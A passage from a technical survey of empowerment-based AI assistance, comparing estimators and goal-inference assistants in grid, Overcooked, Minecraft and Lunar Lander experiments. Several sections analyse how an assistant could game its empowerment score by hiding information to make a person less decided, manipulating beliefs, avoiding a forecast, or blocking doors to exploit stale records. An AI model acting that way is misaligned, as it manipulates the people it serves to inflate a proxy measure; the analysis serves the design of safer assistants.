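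Having the assistant look further ahead helps when the person can walk back out of the tunnel, as the same grid experiments showed. It doesn't help if the tunnel is one-way, because the lost options never come back. In a fully reversible world, a long enough horizon gives nearly every position the same score. The assistant then has no reason to block the tunnel, but it also has no reason to clear a shortcut that only saves time.

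Having a child is more like the one-way tunnel. A family that could choose among ten holiday destinations before and four afterwards loses 1.32 bits of empowerment each time it chooses. A longer horizon adds years of restricted holidays. It could also add the new things that the family can do with a child, but only if the designer includes them in the state. Whether estimated empowerment rises or falls could then depend on how the designer defines the state, whatever the family thinks about having children.

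Another reply is to combine empowerment with a reward for the goal. This can stop an assistant from hovering when the pilot wants to land, because the designer knows the goal in advance. But nobody can tell an assistant in advance which families want children, and an assistant that tries to infer this faces the same risks as goal inference. Weighting empowerment against the reward to suit one person also still ignores losses to other people.

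Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest a constrained objective for cases like the dead end. One version would require the assistant to keep the person's choice above a minimum instead of maximising it. With a minimum of 1 bit, the assistant could let the person walk to the end of the tunnel. But it would still resist someone who wanted to lock away their phone for the evening if that took them below the minimum. It would also need another reason to help people who were already above the minimum.

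### Making the person less decided

An assistant can raise effective empowerment, just as it can raise immediate choice, by making someone less sure what to do. Suppose two routes lead to different places, one worth 4 and the other worth 1. With β = 1, the person takes the better route 95% of the time. Their effective empowerment is 0.28 bits and their average reward is 3.86. If the assistant hides a sign so that the routes seem equally good, the person chooses at random. Effective empowerment rises to 1 bit, but the average reward falls to 2.5.

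Using capacity instead removes this incentive because capacity doesn't depend on the agent's policy, as *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Capacity is 1 bit whether or not the person can see the sign, so the assistant also gains nothing by putting the sign back.

Capacity is also harder to estimate. *Scaling Empowered Agents* proves that an agent can improve a lower bound on it by alternately learning to recognise its skills and training on the result. This works for an agent that can practise new skills, but an assistant can't make a person practise every possible way of behaving. If it has only the person's usual behaviour to learn from, its bound may be little better than effective empowerment.

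Capacity also includes control over things that don't matter. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives a formal example in which an agent gets full credit for setting a variable that has no effect on its task, even though it doesn't know the variable it needs to know. The paper's proposed "relevance gate" excludes such irrelevant variables, but an assistant would need to know something about the person's task to use it.

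*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) instead measures how well a person could attain a wide range of possible goals, given what they know about the assistant and what they expect of others. Indecision doesn't by itself raise this score, and the assistant doesn't have to identify the person's current goal. But because the measure depends on what people believe, an assistant could potentially raise it by changing those beliefs. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* lists strategic manipulation of beliefs among the possible side effects of a similar objective.

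### Leaving information out

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a person takes an umbrella whenever a perfectly accurate forecast predicts rain. If the assistant can see the forecast, it learns nothing more about the weather from the umbrella, and the mutual information is 0. If it can't see the forecast, it can predict the rain perfectly from the umbrella, and the mutual information is 1 bit. ESR would then count that bit as the person's control over the weather, and an assistant that could choose where to look would have a reason to avoid the forecast.

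This is the same confusion between prediction and control as in Lemma B.1. It arises when the assistant leaves something out of its description of the *present*. Leaving details out of only the description of the future state can't raise the true mutual information, because a less detailed description never contains more information about the action.

Capacity solves the problem if the assistant has a simulator, because the assistant can simulate taking the umbrella on dry days and find that the weather doesn't change. If the assistant estimates capacity from recorded behaviour, it will make the same mistake as ESR, because the records contain no dry days with an umbrella. A longer horizon wouldn't correct this, and adding a reward for the goal would only reduce the error's weight.

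A more direct solution is to compute the score from sensors the assistant can't control. The assistant then can't look away on purpose, but people also act on things no sensor records, such as a forecast they heard on the phone.

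## What happens to the estimate when the model of the human's actions is wrong?

To estimate a person's influence, an assistant needs a human model: a list of the actions open to the person and, for most estimators, how often the person takes each one. The model can be wrong in four ways:

- The list is right but the probabilities are wrong. The assistant might assume that a person uses four doors equally often when they take one of them 97% of the time.
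- The list is wrong. It might include stairs that a wheelchair user cannot climb, or leave out a hatch that the person can open but the assistant has never noticed.
- The person's behaviour has changed since the assistant collected its data, for example because they now work in a different office.
- The person adapts to the assistant. If a robot often stands in one doorway, they may stop trying to use it.

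An assistant with a wrong list of the human's actions can fail to help. Suppose a wheelchair user is on the ground floor of a four-storey building, and boxes block the lift but not the stairs. The person can reach only one floor, so their empowerment is 0 bits. An assistant that lists climbing the stairs as one of their actions counts four reachable floors, or 2 bits, and estimates that clearing the lift would add nothing. Clearing it would actually raise the person's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits.

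Leaving out an action the person can take can lead the assistant to do harm. Suppose someone has to leave a room by a door or a hatch, which lead to different places. If the hatch is missing from the list of actions, the assistant estimates the person's capacity as 0 bits whether or not it stacks boxes against the hatch, but the boxes would cut the true capacity from 1 bit to 0. Adding actions to the list can raise the capacity but never lower it, so imaginary abilities can make the estimate too high and missing ones can make it too low.

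When a person adapts to an assistant, a model fitted to their new behaviour can hide the assistant's effect on their empowerment. Suppose a person goes to the kitchen and the office equally often until a robot starts standing in the office doorway, and they stop trying to go to the office. A model fitted to their new behaviour gives the office a probability of 0, so the robot estimates that moving would not increase the person's empowerment. But if the robot moved and the person noticed and returned to their old habits, they would regain 1 bit of empowerment.

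### Which estimators are exposed to which errors

| Estimator | Wrong probabilities | Wrong list of actions | Changed behaviour | Adaptation to the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random rollouts | Always | Yes | Only if abilities change | No |
| Policy entropy | Yes | Misses unused abilities | Yes, if the policy model is old | Yes |
| Learned representations with stored records | Little, with enough recent records | Misses unused abilities | Yes, until new records replace old ones | Yes |
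| Language-model likelihoods | Yes, if the person writes unusually | Little, since the model can score any text | Yes | Yes, if the person picks up the model's phrasing |

Random rollouts use no records of behaviour, so they can't become outdated when behaviour changes. But people don't act at random, so the action probabilities are wrong from the start. The game companion that fled from the player had this problem. Rollouts also depend entirely on the list of actions. In AvE's grid experiments, Du and colleagues assume that the human can move into any adjacent free cell. This is true of their simulated human, but many real people can't get through every gap.

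Policy entropy depends directly on the probabilities of the human's actions. If someone uses two doors equally often and the model puts the split at 90% and 10%, the estimate is 0.47 bits instead of 1. If they always use the same door and the model assumes an even split, the estimate is 1 bit instead of 0.

In the grid experiments of *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, the leader learned its policy beside a helper that acted at random, then stopped learning while the real assistant trained, so it could not adapt to the assistant. Franzmeyer and colleagues got the same outcomes when they trained both agents together from scratch. This is mildly reassuring, although a leader heading for one apple in a tiny grid has few ways to adapt. Their estimator also predicts the leader's next n steps as if the assistant stood still, so it leaves out how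 the leader would react to the assistant's movements during those steps.

Learned representations such as ESR's count only actions that occur in the records, so they can't include imaginary abilities, but they also miss actions that nobody has tried yet, such as opening an unused hatch. A more serious weakness is that the records may be out of date.

With a language model, the estimate depends on how surprising the person's words are to the model. Let p be the true probabilities of the person's next word and q the model's. The average surprise is

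H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) measures how much the person still has to decide, and the divergence D(p ‖ q) measures how badly the model fits them. Suppose an engineer always uses the same technical term at a given point in a report, and the model gives that term a probability of 1%. The surprise is 6.6 bits, all of it from the divergence, because the engineer had nothing to decide.

### When the average future comes from old habits

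If an assistant simulates a person's actions using the wrong probabilities, as in random rollouts, it estimates the mutual information for an imaginary person who acts that way. That value can be higher or lower than the real person's.

ESR instead observes the real person's actions and compares what follows each one with an average future. Only the average may come from the wrong probabilities. Call these probabilities q, and let P_q be the average of the futures P_a when the actions follow q. The estimate is then

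Σ π_H(a) D(P_a ‖ P_q)

Section 2 showed that replacing P_H, the average future under the person's true policy, with another distribution adds the divergence between the two to the true mutual information, I_H. Therefore

estimate = I_H + D(P_H ‖ P_q)

Since a divergence is never negative, a wrong average can only make the estimate too high. The excess is at most D(π_H ‖ q), the divergence between the true and assumed action probabilities, because two ways of acting are no easier to tell apart by the futures they lead to than by the actions themselves.

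In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, the networks learn from stored episodes, some of which may predate a change in the person's habits. Suppose a person always took the left of two doors and now always takes the right. Their effective empowerment is 0 both before and after the change, because they are completely predictable. But if only 10% of the stored visits come from after the change, the right-hand room appears in only 10% of the stored futures, and each new visit scores log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits, even though two doors can give a capacity of at most 1 bit. The score falls to 1 bit when half the stored visits are new and to 0.15 bits when 90% are.

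An assistant trained on this reward would gain from making people change their habits. It could block the left-hand door, collect a high score until the records reflected the new habit, and then block the right-hand door instead. Blocking someone's favourite door can raise their true effective empowerment (section 2), but here the estimate rises while the true value stays at 0.

Drawing the actions from the stored records as well would not solve the problem, because the assistant would then measure the mutual information of a person who mixes old and new habits. That is 0.47 bits when 10% of the records are new and 1 bit when half are. Using only recent records would reduce the error, but the smaller amount of data would make the estimates noisier.

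The predicted futures P_a can also be out of date, because ESR looks about ten steps ahead and the result depends on what the person does after the first step. If the assistant uses a prediction Q_a in place of P_a, the formula becomes

estimate = I_H + D(P_H ‖ P_q) − Σ π_H(a) D(P_a ‖ Q_a)

Here P_q can be any predicted average, including one the assistant learned separately. The last term lowers the estimate, so stale data can make the estimate too high or too low. For example, suppose the person used to walk in the garden after going through the left-hand door, but now goes to the library instead. They may have just as much control as before, but their actual futures now fit the old predictions poorly.

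### Ranking matters more than level

An assistant usually has to choose between actions, so it can choose the wrong one if the estimate ranks them in the wrong order. An estimate that is too high by the same amount for every action does little harm, because the ranking stays the same.

Suppose a faulty drinks machine has five buttons. The tea and coffee buttons both give plain hot water, and the three soup buttons all give tomato soup. An assistant has time for one repair. Option A makes the three soup buttons give different soups, and option B makes the tea and coffee buttons give different drinks. The person never has soup, and presses tea half the time and coffee the other half.

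A uniform model assigns each button a probability of 20%. The table compares the estimate from this model with the real person's effective empowerment, the capacity, and a mixed estimate. The mixed estimate uses the person's real actions but calculates the average future from the uniform model.

| Repair | Uniform model (bits) | Mixed estimate (bits) | Real person (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
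| None | 0.97 | 1.32 | 0 | 1 |
| A: separate the soups | 1.92 | 1.32 | 0 | 2 |
| B: separate tea and coffee | 1.37 | 2.32 | 1 | 1.58 |

With the uniform model, the assistant repairs the soups, which does nothing for this person. The model overestimates option A by 1.92 bits and option B by 0.37 bits. An assistant that picks the higher estimate can lose at most the difference between the two errors, which is 1.55 bits here. The actual loss is 1 bit.

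The mixed estimate ranks the repairs correctly because the average it uses is wrong in the same way for each one, which makes every row too high by 1.32 bits. With stale records, the excess is large only where the person's habits have changed. The assistant might then prefer a hall with two doors, where someone has just switched from one to the other, to a hall where they choose freely among four, because the two-door hall would score 3.3 bits and the four-door hall 2.

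Fitting the model to the person's habits ranks the options correctly in this example, but it can fail if those habits change. Suppose a doctor tells the person to give up tea and coffee, and they start choosing equally among the soups. Option A is then worth 1.58 bits and option B is worth nothing. An assistant that knew this change was possible should repair the soups if the probability of the change is above 39%, the point at which the two options have equal expected value. A model fitted only to past behaviour gives the change a probability of 0.

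A designer could give each unused button a small probability, such as 1%. Separating the soups would then gain 0.05 bits, compared with 0.97 for separating tea and coffee. That is enough to discourage the assistant from removing the soup buttons for no reason, but not enough to make repairing them a priority. The probability also doesn't reflect what is at stake. Any realistic model would give a tiny probability to a fire exit that someone uses once in a lifetime.

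### What mismatched human models do to assistance

No known study varies the error in a human model and measures how an empowerment estimate changes. The closest evidence comes from cooperative games in which the assistant knows the shared reward or infers the person's goal. These experiments measure how much the assistant helps, not how well it estimates empowerment.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why wrong expectations are especially harmful in cooperation. In a competitive game, the opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that plans for a perfect opponent. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner may choose a move that needs the partner's help. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1, the worst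 possible result.

They tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot and serve the soup. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and split the records in two. They used one half to train a cloned human, a program that imitates recorded choices, for agents to practise with, and the other half to train a separate clone that stood in for the real human in tests.

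Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, did very well together but much worse with the test human. Agents that had practised with the first clone did much better with the test human, but still worse than agents that had practised with the test human itself. Carroll and colleagues attribute this difference to inaccuracy in the first clone. With real people the pattern was similar but weaker.

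A planning algorithm was more fragile. It did well with an exact model of its partner, but could do much worse with the imperfect clone because the agents got stuck. So even a model made from real human data can be harmful if the assistant relies too much on its exact predictions. An empowerment assistant that planned around one predicted route might have the same problem, though the experiment didn't test this.

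*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compares human models in more detail. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a world based on *Minecraft*, without knowing what the house should look like. The paper tests eight human models and scores each by its cross-entropy, the average surprise of real people's actions under the model. Because the people were the same for every model, differences in cross-entropy are differences in D(π_H ‖ q), which limits the excess from a wrong average.

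The table shows four of the eight. PPO and AlphaZero are reinforcement-learning methods, used here to train simulated builders that pursue the reward. The piKL model combines a clone with planning. The last column is the percentage of the house completed after ten minutes of building alone.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, building alone | House completed |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% |
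| AlphaZero, nearly optimal | 6.85 | 100% |
| Cloned from human play | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL, clone plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The PPO model approximates the noisily rational human that much of the theory assumes, and it predicted people very badly. If the scores are in nats, as is usual, a model that gave equal probability to each of the more than 20,000 possible actions in this world would score about 10, which is better than PPO.

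Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with all eight. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. Those trained with the piKL models did best overall, although the plain clone predicted the next action slightly better. The clone's small errors seem to accumulate over many steps, which would explain why it built so slowly. An estimator that predicts many steps ahead could have the same problem, so a designer should also check that a human model reaches the right states at the right speed.

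This is good evidence that the human model affects the quality of help, but only one of the eight assistants was tested with real people. It had trained with the piKL model in the table, and 16 participants rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. Researchers could use the same design to study empowerment by estimating it under each human model, training an assistant on each estimate, and checking whether the help got worse when the rankings did.

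Adaptation had a small effect in the same data. When predicting people with a helper, a clone trained on people building alone scored 2.15, and a clone trained on people with a helper scored 2.06. The data came from 18 recorded games by five people, so this difference could easily be noise.

Other work suggests that adaptation matters more over time. *Overcooked* players adapt to their partners in ways that are hard to predict, so *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested its agents with 25 real players. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) shows mathematically that an algorithm can start with a perfect estimate of how a person weighs evidence and still become inaccurate, because the person learns and the estimate stays the same.

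### Making the estimate less dependent on one model

Capacity can be calculated without action probabilities, so using it avoids the errors that come from misjudged habits, old records or someone giving up on a blocked door. But an assistant that maximises capacity doesn't always choose the most useful help. In the drinks-machine example, it favours the soups, just as it does with the uniform model.

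The capacity estimate also depends on correctly listing the actions the person can take, and a longer list isn't always safer. If an assistant isn't sure whether someone can climb stairs, it should assume they can when deciding whether to block the stairs, and assume they can't when deciding whether they need the lift. More generally, it should calculate the capacity with and without the uncertain action, and avoid doing anything that would be seriously harmful in either case.

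Another approach is to combine estimates from several models of the human. For the game of tag, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the leader's policy entropy with five separately trained networks and used the median, which reduced the noise in the reward. It is important to combine the estimates rather than the policies, because averaging the policies counts disagreement between the models as entropy. If one model predicts that a person always goes left and another that they always go right, each gives an entropy of 0, but the average of the two policies is an even split, which has an entropy of 1 bit.

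Averaging can also balance habit against unused options. If the assistant at the drinks machine averaged the estimates from the uniform model and the habit model, it would repair tea and coffee unless the uniform model had more than 64% of the weight. But there is no neutral way to choose this weight, because it depends on how likely the person is to change their habits and how much the other options would matter if they did.

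Using several models of the human helps only if at least one of them resembles the person. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from *Overcooked* in which a human dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. The human's partner, an agent trained with many simulated partners (a method called fictitious co-play), ignores this preference and adds onions, which produces worthless mixed soups. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, an agent that had practised with deliberately different ways of cooperating scored higher in one kitchen than an expert human partner did. The paper attributes this partly to the agent having found several conventions that people use.

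A third option is to model people's limitations explicitly. This could correct the estimate for the door with the six-digit keypad, because the model would include that the person doesn't know the code. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* takes this approach, with a model of how people would act given each possible goal.

The estimate depends on the details of the model. For example, if a noisily rational person chooses between routes worth 4 and 1 with β = 1, their effective empowerment is 0.28 bits. If the assistant assumes β = 2, it estimates 0.025 bits, less than a tenth of the true figure.

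The noisily rational model also treats a person's mistakes as independent of one another, but people often make the same mistake repeatedly. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) studied this systematic suboptimality, and Myers and colleagues took the cloned human for their *Overcooked* tests from that paper. Suppose people at a junction turn left 30% of the time overall. If each person turns left on 30% of their visits, each has an effective empowerment of 0.88 bits. If 30% of people always turn left and the rest always turn right, each has 0 bits. A model fitted to the overall frequencies can't distinguish these cases, but one that uses each person's earlier choices can. In the *Minecraft* experiments, giving the clone a memory lowered its cross-entropy from 2.13 to 1.89 for people building alone.

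## Do the estimators help in simulated tasks?

In simulations, the person being helped is a program that behaves the same way in every trial, so researchers can test several assistants with the same person. The earliest simulated comparison of empowerment with goal inference, from 2020, is also the most favourable to empowerment.

### Freeing a trapped person

In Du and colleagues' grid, a simulated human always steps greedily towards a goal but can't move the blocks in the way. The assistant can move a block into any adjacent free cell. It observes the human and the blocks but not the goal, and a trial fails if the human doesn't reach the goal within 1,000 steps. Du and colleagues highlight two starting positions, one with the human trapped in a corner by two blocks and the other with the human in the centre and a block on each of the four sides. They ran 100 trials from each, with randomly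 placed goals.

The rival assistant infers the human's goal and updates its estimate after every step the human takes. Du and colleagues gave it either two candidate goals or every cell in the grid, and in some of the two-candidate trials neither candidate was the true goal. They also included an oracle assistant, which was given the true goal.

| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps |
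|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |
| Goal inference, two candidates including the goal | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, goal missing | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every cell a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, counting end states | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment, variance proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |

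Goal inference was as reliable as empowerment, and faster, when it had a short and correct list of goals. In the centre, the human needed 4.8 steps with the empowerment assistant, about two and a half times as many as with the oracle. This is presumably because an assistant that doesn't know the goal often opens the wrong side first.

The means leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look better than it is. Its mean of 2.27 steps in the centre covers only the half of the trials in which the human reached the goal. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, that mean would be about 501.

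Nearly all of this gap comes from one kind of failure. Suppose the human is trapped in the centre and wants to reach the cell two steps to the east. The human can't walk anywhere, so the assistant has little evidence about the goal. It guesses, and pushes the eastern block one cell further east, onto the goal. The human steps east and waits beside the block. According to Du and colleagues, the human can now do nothing more to inform the assistant, so the assistant never moves the block and the trial runs out of time.

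But waiting is evidence too. Suppose someone stands still 5% of the time when their goal is free and 90% of the time when it is under a block. Each wait then multiplies the odds that a block covers the goal by 18, and three waits multiply them by more than 5,800. An assistant that considers every cell as a possible goal could use this to infer that a block is in the way. The 50% success rate therefore seems to be due more to how this assistant interprets behaviour than to how many goals it considers. The problem is harder if the true goal is missing from the list, like the cellar in section 1.

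Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when the person gets stuck. Moving the block off the goal would give the human one more place to go, so an empowerment assistant has a reason to move it even if it doesn't know the goal is there. The variance proxy is less dependable here. It failed once in 200 trials because an inaccurate estimate led the assistant to block the goal.

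The two starting positions also suit empowerment. Someone shut in by blocks benefits from getting out whatever their goal is, so the assistant loses little by not knowing it. Du and colleagues highlight these cases because a trapped person needs help most, but the results are weaker evidence about helping people who can already move freely and need something specific.

### The same grid with more blocks

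In 2024, *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* tested ESR on the same kind of task with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. The paper tracks the human's reward as the assistant learns, rather than counting successes, and averages the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

With two blocks, AvE and ESR reached about the same level, but AvE reached it sooner. This is unsurprising, since AvE can compute its score from rollouts straight away, whereas ESR first has to learn its representations. With five or more blocks, ESR earned clearly more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Du and colleagues' goal-inference method and a newer reward-inference method also failed on all but the easiest version.

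Oddly, AvE failed with five blocks but freed the human every time with four. Myers and colleagues describe AvE as the variance of random rollouts, so they may have tested the proxy rather than the count, but the proxy also freed the human every time with four blocks in the centre. Differences in the starting positions or the training may matter more than the extra block. No known study has independently repeated either experiment.

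AvE may have done poorly because its score includes the positions of the blocks. The person's position supplies two of the six coordinates when there are two blocks, but only two of 22 when there are ten, so the assistant could raise its score mainly by keeping the blocks mobile. An assistant that moves at random has no such aim, and it is unlikely to leave a block in the wrong place for long.

Myers and colleagues take the grid results as evidence that ESR estimates empowerment effectively. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment measures how well the human does, not how accurate the estimate is. An inaccurate estimate could also lead to good behaviour, for example if it happened to reward the assistant for moving blocks away from the human.

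### Cooking with a cloned partner

Myers and colleagues also tested ESR in *Overcooked*, with the cloned human from section 7. The reward-inference baseline uses IQ-Learn, which learns how much future reward each action leads to and then derives a reward function from that. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
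| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 ± 5.4 | 60.3 ± 0.3 | 36.7 ± 1.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 ± 0.7 | 6.0 ± 0.2 | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 ± 4.1 | 39.2 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 1.3 | 69.3 |

ESR has the highest average in every kitchen. The cramped-room figures come from 15 seeds and the coordination-ring figures from only five. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds for asymmetric advantages.

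The baselines are weak, however. A random assistant did about as well as reward inference in two kitchens and much better in the cramped room. An assistant that had learned a roughly correct reward function and trained on it properly should beat a random one, so either the inference or the training must have gone badly wrong. The comparison with reward inference therefore can't show that empowerment is better than goal inference in general. A more informative comparison is with the random assistant, which ESR beat by 21%, 40% and 32% in the three kitchens.

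AvE's result in the cramped room also needs explaining. The paper describes AvE as no better than random, but it scored far worse (5.1 against 69.3). Random rollouts would hardly ever complete the many ordered steps needed to make a dish, so AvE's empowerment estimate gives the assistant little information about cooking. This might explain why the assistant didn't help, but a result so far below random suggests that it often got in the way.

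Two more baselines would have helped. One is an assistant that stands still, because random movement may itself help or hinder the cook. The other is an assistant trained on the game's actual reward, which would show how much improvement was possible. ESR also seems to have been trained with the same clone it was tested with, and Carroll and colleagues' results in section 7 suggest it would score lower with an unfamiliar cook.

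The paper describes an episode in the coordination ring that shows what ESR rewards. One pot was nearly full and another was empty. The assistant waited for the human to put an onion in the empty pot, then added another there. Myers and colleagues explain that the assistant follows the human's lead because this gives the human's actions more impact. But filling the nearly full pot might have produced a soup sooner, and it would have helped the human more if they had overlooked that pot.

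### Scoring robots by their effect on pedestrians

Researchers can also use an empowerment estimate to evaluate a robot that wasn't trained on it. Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, do this for robots that move through crowds. They describe each pedestrian's situation with an occupancy map, a grid centred on the pedestrian that records which nearby cells contain someone and how fast those people are moving. Three neural networks then work together:

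- The source network gives the probability ω(a | z) that the pedestrian takes action a, given the current map z.
- The transition network predicts the next map, z′.
- The planning network looks at the next map and gives a probability q(a | z′) that action a led to it.

The estimate is the average of log q(a | z′) − log ω(a | z). If a pedestrian is equally likely to choose any of four directions and the next map makes the choice obvious, the estimate is log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If the next map gives no information about the direction, the estimate is 0.

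Baddam and colleagues define empowerment as the maximum over all policies but train the source network to imitate recorded actions. Their estimate is therefore closer to effective empowerment, and it covers only one step.

The printed training objective for the planning network has a more serious problem. It rewards the network only for choosing actions to which the source network gives high probability, not for identifying the action actually taken. Its entropy term also has the wrong sign. According to the text, this term keeps the predictions varied, but minimising the printed loss would make them less varied. With the sign corrected and a weight of 1, the loss would be lowest when the planning network copied the source network, and the estimate would then be 0 however much control the pedestrian had. The published estimates do vary, so the code may use a different objective.

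In the experiment, a robot and several simulated pedestrians start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. The pedestrians follow ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance rule. The robot follows ORCA, moves in a straight line at constant speed, or uses one of two policies learned by reinforcement learning, SARL and SAC. Each of these four methods was tested in 500 trials.

The pedestrians' estimated empowerment fell as everyone met near the centre and recovered afterwards. It was also lower in larger crowds. A conventional discomfort score stayed at zero until people came very close, then jumped, so empowerment gave earlier warning of crowding. The average scores differed between robots far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 10⁻²⁶⁵), and SAC and the straight-line robot each differed from all the others.

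These results show that the score changes with the robot's behaviour, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better robot, because a collision ends the trial and the average then covers only the time before it. Suppose a pedestrian has 2 bits of empowerment for five seconds, 1 bit for ten seconds in the crowd, and 2 bits for the last five. The average over the whole walk is 1.5 bits, but if the robot hits someone after seven seconds, it is 1.7 bits. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that less successful robots can score higher for this reason, and they measure success separately. SAC completed 99% of its trials without colliding or running out of time, compared with 45.6% for ORCA, 44% for SARL and 5% for the straight-line robot.

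They also say that user studies are needed to test whether the score matches how pedestrians feel. An earlier paper, *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), went further by using pedestrians' empowerment as part of the robot's training reward. It reports socially compliant behaviour, but again only in simulation.

### Stronger goal-inference assistants

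Goal inference has improved considerably since it was compared with AvE and ESR. The *Minecraft* building task of Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than 20 possible goals.

A neural network predicts which of ten block types belongs at each of the 1,100 locations in the building area, based on what the human has done so far, so the assistant doesn't have to list all these houses. The network also predicts the human's next action. A search procedure uses both predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one. The table shows the results for two of the simulated builders from section 7, on houses the assistant had not seen in training.

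| Simulated builder | Human actions, alone | Human actions, with assistant | House completed, alone | House completed, with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from human play | 200 | 158 | 70.8% | 79.8% |
| piKL, clone plus planning | 245 | 179 | 90.0% | 92.6% |

The assistant placed about a quarter of the house itself. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone.

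In the same paper, Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, but it didn't help. The cloned builder took 203 actions with it and 200 without it. They think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. A reader who saw only this weak baseline might have wrongly concluded that goal inference doesn't work with so many goals.

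So the failures of goal inference in the block-moving grid don't show that having many possible goals is itself the problem. The human builder can also correct the assistant's mistakes. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the others. The trapped human in Du and colleagues' grid could not move a block off the goal or point at it.

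Goals that the assistant has never considered are still a problem. The training and test houses come from the same collection, so the results don't show what the assistant would do if someone wanted to build a ship. It might keep adding walls and a roof, just as the assistant in the grid kept helping with the wrong goal.

Newer systems try to generate possible goals as they go. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a language model that also processes images to propose several goals and give each a probability. Training doesn't require labels of the person's true goal. The model earns more reward when its proposals explain the person's actions well, plus a bonus for spreading its probability over more than one goal. If two goals are equally plausible beforehand and the person's actions are twice as likely under one of them, the model earns the most reward by giving them probabilities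 of two thirds and one third, as Bayes' rule requires.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated households and in a grid where a human wants to bring two coloured blocks together. Their helper did better than earlier methods for inferring goals, and they also tried it with real people. They point out that an assistant can't save much work if it waits too long, but may help with the wrong goal and have to undo what it did if it commits too early. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) also argues for keeping several hypotheses, and criticises an earlier system, CASPER, for committing to one.

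*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines the theoretical limits of such assistants. In its setting, a human and an assistant interact many times, but only the human knows the relevant facts, and the assistant has to learn from the human's actions. The paper gives efficient algorithms with which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would earn, and proves that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Progress towards the 63% can be slow. The bound on the shortfall per round shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a suitable learning algorithm, which real people may not do.

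Empowerment assistants have not had comparable tests. Ji and colleagues, from the group behind ESR, use only small examples in the group's latest theoretical work and include no experiments on assistance. They know of no method that maximises the capacity in large continuous environments, so the larger simulations have tested only effective empowerment and rougher substitutes. No known study compares an empowerment assistant with one of the newer goal-inference systems on the same task.

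The *Minecraft* task would be a demanding test because the builder is not trapped. Suppose the assistant adds a roof block that the human wants. The finished house is now one action closer, but every structure without that block is one action further away, so the number of structures the human could build in the next ten actions stays about the same. An assistant maximising capacity would gain almost nothing by building the roof. It would gain more by clearing rubble that kept the human from reaching part of the site.

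## Do they help people who share control of a machine?

In shared control, commands from a person and an assistant jointly drive one machine, such as a drone or a wheelchair. The person can't bypass the assistant, so an assistant with a poor objective can leave them with less control than they had alone. Du and colleagues tested AvE in this setting with 20 people and believe this was the first trial of empowerment-based assistance with real users.

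The participants played Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player must land a craft between two flags. Most people crash. The player has six commands, which are to steer left, steer right or not steer, each with the main engine on or off. The landing site moves every time. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 frames per second.

### A copilot that overrules bad commands

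The set-up comes from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which calls the person the pilot and the assistant the copilot. The copilot can't see the flags, so it has to use the pilot's commands to work out where to go. It uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates each command's value, the total future reward expected after giving it. The reward includes penalties for speed and tilt, a large bonus for landing at the right site and a large penalty for crashing.

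A copilot that always gave the most valuable command would make the pilot's keys useless, and people steer partly by watching what their last command did. So this copilot passes on any command that is good enough:

value of command − lowest value ≥ (1 − α) × (highest value − lowest value)

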